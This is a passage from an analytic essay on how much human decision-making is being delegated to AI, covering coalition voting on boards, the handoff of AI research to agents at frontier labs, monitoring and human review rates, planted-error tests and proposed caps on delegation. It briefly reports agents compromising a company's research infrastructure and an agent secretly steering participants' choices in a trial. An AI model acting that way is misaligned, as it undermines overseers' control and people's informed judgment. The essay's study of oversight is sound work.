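Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider participation thresholds, meaning minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions. These would apply in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the composition of coalitions among the AI risks it measures. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in The Washington Stand, goes further and calls for the institute to set enforceable thresholds,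 but describes this as RAND's recommendation.

A legal threshold meant to protect reversibility would have to let people decide without AI, at least on whether AI keeps its role. Requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would not ensure this. A five-seat board with three AI directors could comply by requiring four votes for every decision, since the AI directors would then always need a person's support. The two people could block new proposals, but they would need two AI votes to pass anything of their own, including a motion to remove the AI directors.

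Some company law may already be stricter than that. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports a legal consultancy's view that South African law requires humans to make corporate decisions. Directors who adopt an AI's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgement rule, which shields them from liability for honest, informed decisions that turn out badly. This gives them a personal reason not to approve AI output without checking it. However, a court is likely to examine how they decided only after a decision has gone wrong and somebody has sued.

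Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, because each change on its own may not look catastrophic. Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. Breadth is a useful addition to the indicators in government registers. If an AI system that summarises a board's papers also starts to propose budgets and rank suppliers, its influence may grow without a new vote or even a new register entry.

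The last recommendation is to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. According to Moon and Boudreaux, restoring it requires the organisation to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and the arrangements people need to deliberate together. A board could hold one meeting a year for which people prepare all the papers and options themselves, then compare these with what the AI would have provided.

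Such a meeting would test skill, but to test reversibility the board would also need to check whether its human members had enough votes to remove the AI directors, and which of the company's operations would stop if they did. A company might pass the skill test and still find that its ordering, payroll and accounts all depend on the system it wants to remove.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a reason to repeat these tests often. Their mathematical model of human capability and delegation assumes that learning requires both existing capability and practice, and that people forget skills they don't use. Someone who delegates more therefore practises less, becomes less capable and finds it harder to learn the skill again. The model, which they calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, has a critical threshold for catastrophic loss of capability.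 If real organisations have such thresholds, an organisation could pass a test comfortably and fail badly a few years later. The threshold result depends partly on the model's assumptions, so repeated tests would also help check it.

### Decisions without seats or votes

Few organisations have given AI a formal vote. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that boards use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. People hold all the seats on these boards, so counting seats would not capture this use of AI.

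Researchers can sometimes work out the coalitions even where nobody votes. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office receives an AI recommendation to grant or refuse each claim and is free to ignore it, so the caseworker can decide alone. The office then requires a supervisor to approve any departure from the recommendation. The supervisor now sees a claim only when the caseworker disagrees with the AI, and settles it by allowing or refusing the departure.

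Any two of the three can now overrule the third, as on a three-member committee with majority voting. The office has given the AI as much formal power as the caseworker or the supervisor through what looks like a routine quality check. A register might not show this, because the AI may settle no more claims than before even though the new rule changes who can overrule whom. The coalition model is more useful here than on an ordinary board, where the number of human seats and the voting rule already show whether people can decide without the AI.

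The coalition model is much harder to apply to work with no clear moment of decision. Officials, ministers, lobbyists and members of parliament all contribute to a law, and any of them may use AI to write their part. Researchers would have to judge whose agreement was necessary, and different judgments would produce different coalitions. There is also no obvious way to combine the coalitions of a ministry, a bank and a newspaper, so the end state is easier to define for a board than for a country.

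A count of coalitions, like the delegated share, doesn't measure what people gain from AI. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his own agency, for example by letting him build apps and simulations.

### Who follows whom

Counting coalitions treats three AI directors as three separate members, but they may almost always agree if they run on the same model with similar instructions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate at first, so a handful of them could in effect make decisions that used to be spread across millions of people. Three AI directors from competing developers, each instructed to represent different shareholders, might disagree often. The two people on the board could then regularly find an AI director to vote with them.

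AI directors that vote as a bloc would be powerful even before the third appointment. Suppose AI holds two of the five seats, both AI directors always vote together, and each of the three people is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, independently of everyone else. The AI directors lose only if all three people vote the other way, so they are on the winning side in seven votes out of eight. Each person is on the winning side in five out of eight. The table of coalitions does not show this advantage, because AI cannot yet decide alone.

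But a member can be on the winning side of every vote without controlling the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three with majority voting, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so Zelig meets Arrow's formal definition of a dictator even though he only copies his neighbour. Similarly, an AI director that predicted what most of its colleagues wanted and voted accordingly could win almost every vote without changing any result. To test for this, the board could run the AI director again on the same proposals with different information about its colleagues' views and see whether its votes change.

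A human director may follow the AI in the same way, as the experiments on hiring and medical advice suggest. If one of the three people always votes with two AI directors, AI has a working majority with only two seats, although the table still shows an all-human coalition. Voting records can't show who followed whom. Boudreaux's habit of setting out his own ideas before asking a model anything suggests a way to find out. He does this because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

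A board could ask its directors to record a provisional vote before they receive the AI's analysis. Suppose one director initially disagrees with the AI on 12 proposals in a year, then switches to its position on 11 of them. An auditor should probably count that seat as the AI's if the director can't explain the changes. But if the director can point to facts in the analysis that justified each change, the AI may have been a good adviser.

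## AI research handed to AI agents at frontier companies

AI can take over much of a company's work without having a seat on its board. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, use AI agents to help develop their next models. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research collect what these companies have published about handing AI research to AI agents. Apollo Research studies how AI systems could escape human control. It is also building a tool to monitor AI agents and has announced a pilot in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in closer monitoring.

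They use "handoff" to mean delegating all AI research and development to AI agents, which is complete once no person takes part. They worry most that a company will unknowingly hand its research to an agent with unintended goals, and that the agent could then influence how the company trains and tests later models. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such an agent, but both dangers depend on how much judgment people have kept, so the same figures are relevant to both.

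### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding

Pistillo and colleagues divide handoff into three components. Execution is the work itself, such as writing research code and preparing training data. Review means checking agents' behaviour for harm and their work for quality. Decision-making includes setting research direction and authorising major steps, such as expensive training runs or model releases.

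Companies have handed over most of the execution, are quickly handing over review, and have gone least far in handing over decision-making. One reason for this order is that automating the work makes human checks the slowest step. Suppose a project takes 90 hours of coding and experiments and 10 hours of human review. Cutting the review to 5 hours would save only 5 per cent of the time. But if AI does the 90 hours in one hour, the project takes 11 hours, and the same cut would nearly halve that. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

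### How Anthropic arrived at 26 per cent

The research group Epoch AI has proposed six automation levels for AI research, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely without people. At the lower levels, AI only assists. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), it does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. At AL4 ("AI leads"), it completes most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the results.

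Anthropic used this scale in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company's Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

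Anthropic's own models therefore judged how much Anthropic's models do. If they consistently exaggerate or understate AI's role, this would distort the 26 per cent figure more than it would distort the very large rise since February. The result also depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4, because at least 64 per cent of the work is at AL3. If a different reading moved a quarter of this work up to AL4, the 26 per cent would become 42 per cent.

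The 26 per cent also differs from the delegated share, because people still approve AI-led work. The share that AI decides may be much lower than 26 per cent if people judge each result properly, or far higher if they approve results without checking them and also accept much of what AI produces at AL3. Anthropic acknowledged in February that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand", but the automation levels do not measure how often this happens.

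An overall percentage also doesn't show how the delegated work is distributed. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If these are spread evenly, people still work closely on seven or eight tasks in every line. But AI might instead lead all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. The company would report 26 per cent either way, but in the second case AI would lead two lines of research from the first question to the final result, with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each type of task and identify any line of research that AI leads throughout.

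### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI publishes different figures, most recently in its November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents working without human help now complete 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

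These are success rates for tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they measure how capable the agents are but don't show what share of OpenAI's research the agents do. For example, if researchers hand over 100 tasks and agents complete 46 per cent, agents have done 46 tasks. If researchers then hand over 1,000 harder tasks and agents complete 30 per cent, the success rate has fallen, but agents have done 300 tasks, more than six times as many.

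An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judged whether agents' tasks succeeded between January and July, and that OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excludes much of the work that requires the most judgment, since it is hard to tell whether choosing one research question over another was a success. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

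OpenAI also compares its agents' running time with its staff's working time. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and by November it used 5.7. Running time is easy to count but is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because one researcher can direct several agents or let them decide for themselves.

OpenAI's most relevant figure is that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced in August. This is weak evidence for the company's position that people set the direction, because it measures only the amount of text. An agent might write 50,000 words of code to carry out an experiment and only 20 words to recommend abandoning the project, and the recommendation would add almost nothing to the planning share.

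### Fifty transcripts a week

At Anthropic, AI monitors do most of the checking of agents' actions. Some of these monitors assess an action before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this kind of monitoring blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions in a month.

Other monitors examine transcripts, the records of what agents have done, and flag roughly 100,000 a week for further examination. AI filters and summarises these, and people read about 50.

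Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it says that its monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues use this to estimate how much people review:

| If monitors flag | Transcripts per week | Share that people read |
|---|---|---|
| Two in every thousand | 50 million | 0.0001% |
| One in every thousand | 100 million | 0.00005% |

People read about one in every one or two million transcripts, and one in every 2,000 transcripts that the monitors flag. An earlier report implies that people reviewed between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of sessions run by OpenAI's coding agents.

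The estimate for Anthropic covers only dedicated safety review on its most-used internal platform. It leaves out researchers who read what their own agents produce, so people may see more than 0.0001 per cent of agents' work. It also counts every transcript equally, whether an agent corrected a spelling mistake or redesigned an experiment.

In practice, people can't read every transcript. If each one takes ten minutes, reading 50 million a week would require more than 200,000 full-time reviewers, and reading just the 100,000 flagged transcripts would require more than 400. Any company with this many agents has to rely on automated monitors, samples or both.

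### What a sample can establish

Reading a tiny percentage of transcripts can still be enough to estimate how often agents make errors, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the total number of transcripts. If reviewers read 3,000 transcripts chosen at random and found no serious errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 transcripts contained a serious error they would recognise. At ten minutes per transcript, this would take 12 or 13 people a week.

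A random sample of 50 without errors would be much less reassuring, since up to about 6 per cent of all transcripts could still contain errors. The 50 that Anthropic's reviewers read aren't a random sample, because AI selects the ones that seem most serious. This is a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but to estimate how much the monitors missed, people would also have to read transcripts that no monitor had flagged.

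Random samples are poor at finding rare problems. If one transcript in a million showed an agent doing something disastrous, there would be 50 to 100 such transcripts a week, but a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. A company needs its monitors to catch these cases, and needs separate tests of how well the monitors work.

Checking transcripts for errors also doesn't show who sets the direction of research. Suppose agents choose 1,000 experiments, of which 900 aim to make a model faster and 100 to make it safer. If every experiment was well designed and honestly carried out, reviewers could read all 1,000 transcripts without finding a mistake and still not know whether anyone at the company wanted this balance.

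To study who sets the direction of research, auditors could pick 200 experiments at random and find out who first proposed each one, which alternatives that person or agent considered, and who could have rejected it. This would give a reasonable estimate of how many experiments agents had initiated. But a random sample could easily miss the few choices that determine hundreds of later experiments, so auditors would have to examine those choices individually.

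### The proposed transparency standard

Governments know little about how much AI research companies have handed to AI agents. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Companies also choose their own measures. OpenAI and Anthropic sort tasks with the same Epoch AI classification, but OpenAI reports success rates and Anthropic reports automation levels, so nobody can add their figures together.

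Pistillo and colleagues propose a minimum standard that would make companies' reports comparable. A task force at the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would draw it up. Their initial suggestions are as follows:

| What a company would report | What this would help show |
|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws in agents' work that both AI monitors and people miss | Whether review catches errors |
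| Time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy | Whether people can keep up |
| Automation level of each type of task, and any line of research that AI leads throughout | How much AI directs, and where |
| Computing power and other resources that agents can use for experiments without approval | How far agents can pursue their own ideas |
| List of major decisions reserved for people | What the company has promised not to delegate |
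| Share of planted flawed proposals for those decisions that people reject | Whether people judge or rubber-stamp |
| Any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway | Whether the company keeps its promise |

Companies could send this information confidentially to government authorities, or publish it in the reports that California and New York already require from AI developers. Outside experts or government assessors would check it. A California state agency recommended in November that companies be required to report automation levels.

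Unlike a simple count of reviews, the measure of time can show which stage is slow. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that, so almost 90 per cent of the delay came after the review had begun. The measure could also warn of a backlog. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, they would need nearly two years, though the company could presumably assign more staff in an emergency.

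The list of reserved decisions would be the most direct protection for human authority, and its purpose is similar to that of RAND's minimum thresholds for human participation. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that it could cover large training runs, releases, internal use of new models, the relaxation of monitoring, and decisions to pause or retire a model. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but hasn't said which. A company that wrote its own list could later shorten it, but publishing the list would at least let outsiders notice.

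Outside checks are important because a company and its assessors can disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

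METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. This is evidence that the agents' work contributes to the acceleration, but research can speed up while people still make every important decision.

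Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used that right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is legitimate and is a good reason to report some of the figures confidentially to a government. The public would then have to trust officials to act on them.

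The proposed standard would record delegation but not limit it, except where a company kept to its list of reserved decisions. It also has no measure of whether researchers could still work without agents. There are early signs that staff rely on them. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where its teams help them fix problems with experiments, and that one team has stopped holding its sessions. The agents may be better at fixing these problems. But to find out whether it could take the work back, a company would have to test its staff without agents.

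### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Some industries already test reviewers with planted errors. US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know, and face sanctions if they don't take part.

AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in this way. Apollo Research has run such tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its human review or the AI summaries that reviewers rely on. OpenAI describes reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

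A company would have to define a successful detection carefully. Suppose it plants 200 flaws. The monitors flag 180, and people read 60 of the flagged cases and recognise the flaw in 48. The review process missed 20 flaws (10 per cent) if a flag counts as a detection, but 152 (76 per cent) if a person has to recognise the flaw. Pistillo and colleagues count a flaw as missed only if neither monitors nor people identify it, which gives the lower figure. However, they also recommend that companies separately report flags that AI resolves without human review, which would make the difference visible.

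They would also use planted errors to test the people who approve major decisions. An agent would submit a deliberately flawed proposal, such as a plan to release a model despite a failed safety test, and the company would record whether the responsible person rejected it. A trial at Anthropic, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, gives good reason to run such tests. In 86 per cent of cases, participants chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. Measuring the agent's influence would also require knowing how often people choose the same option without its advice.

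A company should report both the share of flawed proposals that people reject and the share of sound ones, because somebody who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. A manager who rejects nine out of ten flawed proposals is probably judging them if they reject only one out of ten sound ones, but not if they reject nine out of ten of those too.

Major decisions are also rare, which makes the results imprecise. If a company planted five flawed proposals in a year and its executives rejected four, the score would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. Planting many more would waste the executives' time and make them expect a test. People tend to be more careful when they suspect one, so the score may overstate how well they normally perform. The company could get more data by also testing executives on old proposals,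 though they would know that those decisions had no effect.

Even a perfect score would not rule out agenda control, because agents might have written every proposal the executives saw. To detect that, a company would have to record who proposed each major project and which alternatives it considered.

### What people still decide

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people remain in charge. OpenAI says its staff choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but says AI cannot yet develop its own successor autonomously. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI must not improve itself without human oversight.

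Pistillo and colleagues largely accept this description of the present, finding that senior staff and committees still make major decisions. OpenAI also showed in July that its staff could stop important work. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. Some research continued under stricter controls.

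The pause is better evidence of human authority than a policy document, because people used their power to stop. But it doesn't show how much of the everyday direction of research people still set. Anthropic has described a project in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Suppose a researcher asks agents to make a model's answers more accurate. The agents try 40 ideas, drop 35 and report on the other five, and the researcher picks one as next month's priority. The researcher set the priority, but only from the ideas the agents had chosen to report.

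### One company's total and society's

Anthropic's 26 per cent is one of the few published figures for total delegation to AI within a whole function. It covers only AI research and development at one company, and it could change in a different direction from society's total. For example, benefits offices and banks could hand more decisions to existing models even if Anthropic stopped using agents for research.

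AI research still deserves particular attention because other functions depend on its results. A benefits agency that uses Claude relies on decisions about training and testing that people or AI agents made at Anthropic. If AI agents made most of those decisions, the benefits agency's records would not show it, even if caseworkers still judged every recommendation. Anyone reading a register for the agency would therefore also need to read one for the company that developed its model.

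The companies' figures also don't show how many people share control or whom they answer to. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, as The Decoder describes it, people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Such a company could reserve every major decision for people, and its executives could reject every flawed proposal in a test. But implicit control would be weaker, because the company would no longer need thousands of employees who might have refused to carry out a decision. The public would have no more say in the company's decisions than before, and would depend on a much smaller group to make them.

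## Whether a limit on total delegation could be set and kept

AI companies and public offices could publish excellent figures on how much they delegate to AI and still delegate more every year. Legislators could limit the total directly, or they could rely on requirements to review single decisions, which make delegation more expensive.

### Review as a price on delegation

If a person must review every AI decision, AI saves the employer less money, and some work will stay with people because handing it over doesn't pay. This is the strongest argument for using review of single decisions to limit total delegation, since nobody would have to measure the total for it to work.

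Its effect depends on how long the review takes. In this example, an office settles a million claims a year. A caseworker costs $40 an hour and needs 30 minutes to decide a claim.

| How the office settles a claim | Staff cost per claim | Labour saving | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker decides without AI | $20.00 | None | 300 |
| AI decides and a caseworker reviews for 10 minutes | $6.67 | 67% | 100 |
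| AI decides and a caseworker reviews for 30 seconds | $0.33 | 98% | 5 |

A law that only requires somebody to approve each decision permits the 30-second review, so it barely affects the saving. A ten-minute review reduces the saving by a third, and if the reviewers really judge each claim, those claims don't count as delegated. But the office still needs 200 fewer caseworkers, and the remaining 100 could decide only a third of the claims without AI.

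The office must also pay for the software and for correcting its mistakes. If that costs $15 a claim, the ten-minute review brings the total to $21.67, and leaving the work with caseworkers is cheaper. With the 30-second review, the total is $15.33 and delegation saves money. Once better AI cuts the $15 to $5, delegation saves money with either review. The ten-minute review makes delegation more expensive than casework only while the AI's own costs exceed $13.33 a claim, so it does least to limit the use of cheap, accurate AI, which offices have the most reason to adopt.

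Better AI also makes review harder to defend. If AI gets one claim in 20 wrong and reviewers catch every mistake, the office spends about $133 on ten-minute reviews for each mistake it finds. If AI gets one in 1,000 wrong, the office spends almost $6,700 per mistake, and a minister might reasonably prefer to spend that money on claimants.

The law would also have to ensure that reviewers make a real effort. Staff can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, and adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Starbucks promotion in South Korea that appeared to mock victims of a 1980 massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly suggested. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments. Even careful reviewers might have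 missed the slogan, because somebody reportedly added it later without seeking approval.

In the example, cutting reviews from ten minutes to 30 seconds would save the office more than $6 million a year. Kulveit and colleagues expect the temptation to evade such rules to grow with the value the rules sacrifice. They also suggest taxing revenue generated by AI. A tax of $6.67 a claim would discourage delegation as much as the ten-minute review and would be harder to fake, but it would pay for human judgment only if the government spent the money on that.

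### Who could set a limit

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A company or a government can have this ability, but humanity as a whole "has no defined locus of authority". Its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions, so nobody can set a limit on the total it delegates to AI.

Humanity has sometimes managed without such an authority. Chin and colleagues point out that governments agreed to ban CFCs after scientists found that these chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, which has gradually begun to recover. They also mention the development goals that countries adopted through the United Nations, and argue that slowness can be an advantage when AI influences humanity's goals. But governments wanted to protect the ozone layer, whereas many of them want to delegate more to AI. The United Arab Emirates plans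 to move half of its government services to AI agents within two years, and negotiating a treaty would probably take longer than that.

A limit could, however, cover a single institution or place rather than all of humanity. A parliament can limit what a benefits agency delegates, just as British Columbia capped new disturbance in one territory. Limits on separate functions would leave gaps, especially in culture. Chin and colleagues worry that AI increasingly filters which ideas reach people. No government has, or should have, the authority to decide what share of people's ideas may come from AI.

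Those with authority may also lack a strong incentive to use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave developers, governments and regulators most of the responsibility for addressing them. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, not delegation in particular. Still, a minister who automates a benefits office gets credit for the savings right away, while the public bears most of the harm if a later government can't change how the office works.

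### Competition

Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries, like companies, lose ground if they hold back from AI. If some countries give up AI's economic benefits to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least control. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps".

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated the expected severity of competition as high as that of dangerous AI capabilities, and on average gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These are judgments rather than measured frequencies, and they concern races between AI developers or states. The survey doesn't show how much pressure an ordinary bank or benefits office is under.

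Competitive pressure to delegate to AI varies a lot. Claimants can't take their claims to a rival benefits agency, so a parliament could limit delegation there without putting the agency out of business, though the service would cost more. For banks, a limit on every lender in a country would remove the disadvantage of delegating less, except against foreign competitors.

Companies that delegate too much can also lose out to competitors. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that reportedly handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with 11 for staff. But service deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire people. Customers limited delegation here only because the AI wasn't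 good enough, and they would have no reason to object to an assistant that handled unusual cases well.

AI companies have shown some willingness to slow development. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These delays are short and voluntary, whereas a limit on delegation would have to last for decades and bind organisations that would rather not comply.

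A temporary limit can still be worth having if people use the time it gives them well. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI that argues for people's interests and can keep up with other AI. They acknowledge that limits could be important steps towards these solutions.

### Overseers who rely on AI

An authority that enforced limits on delegation would probably use AI itself. If 500 public offices submitted detailed registers every year, its staff would want software to read them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that reviewing the decisions of an AI-run bureaucracy "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". If the staff approved the software's findings without checking them, the limit on AI would in practice be enforced by the software.

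Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares this with a problem that legislatures already have. They create agencies that know more than they do and may come to pursue different aims. American law has developed several responses:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates questions of major importance.
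- Courts that can't judge whether an agency's conclusion is right can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.
- Agencies must tell the public about proposed rules and consider the comments they receive.

Caputo suggests similar rules for AI that helps govern AI. People might decide some matters themselves, such as the military use of autonomous AI, or have AI help design the rules under close human instruction. On other matters, AI could do the research and propose a threshold for an accountable person to accept or reject. An authority that oversees delegation could likewise let AI compile the registers, but have people set the limits, approve exemptions and recount a sample by hand.

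The comparison between agencies and AI is imperfect, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. People inside an agency may object to what it does, as in-house lawyers did before Robodebt. AI may also give convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Caputo hopes tools for examining how AI reaches its decisions will eventually reveal more than courts can learn about officials' motives.

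Courts usually apply these checks to one rule or decision at a time, so an authority would learn little from them about the total delegated to AI. The limits on what Congress may delegate are more relevant because they don't depend on how well the agency performs.

### Whether a limit would do harm

People often delegate to AI because it helps them, and they can stop if it doesn't, so a cap could force them to accept worse decisions. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and that algorithms can be easier to correct than people. If AI wrongly refuses 1% of claims and caseworkers wrongly refuse 4%, a cap that reserves 400,000 claims a year for caseworkers causes 12,000 more wrongful refusals each year.

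This objection to a cap is serious, but it assumes that delegation is voluntary and revocable. A claimant doesn't choose whether the benefits office uses AI. The office may be able to take back any one process but not all of them at once, and a satisfied user of one process can't tell whether it could take back all of them. The objection is strongest where the people affected can choose for themselves and the organisation has recently shown that it can work without AI.

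### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to dispute publicly whether people should hand decisions to AI that makes better decisions than they do. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the issue in an October lecture, where he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

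On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, objected to treating superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as inevitable. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote, as quoted in Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

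Three days after Wang's post, Axios connected such remarks with Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

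Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accepted that some uses might need to slow down or stop, for example to give people time to adapt to job losses.

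Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) says that Axios stood by its report and that the executives may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests.

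Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful for a single delegation but harder to apply to the total. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but deciding a million of them, with some discretion over what counts as a good reason for missing a deadline, is part of how a state governs. An agency could hand all of these claims to AI without anyone proposing that AI should govern.

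On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and says that pausing work on its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost".

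The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary on the post, the education writer Stephen Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, 2026). Even a strict version would limit what AI can do, not how much people delegate to it. It might keep AI from taking over the hardest work, but a benefits office could still hand nearly all its claims to a model well below the limit.

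### Caps, triggers and duties to keep a function recoverable

A limit on the total could take at least three forms. Legislators could cap the delegated share, start an inquiry when it reaches a certain level, or require an organisation to remain able to do the work without AI. The table applies each form to the agency from the invented register entry, whose delegated share rose from 45 to 83 per cent while the share of work its staff could handle without AI fell from 70 to 20 per cent.

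| Form of limit | Rule for the agency | What the agency must do at the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | AI may settle at most 60% of claims | Stop delegating more | May deny claimants a better service |
| Trigger | An inquiry begins when AI settles 60% | Justify any further delegation | The inquiry may change nothing |
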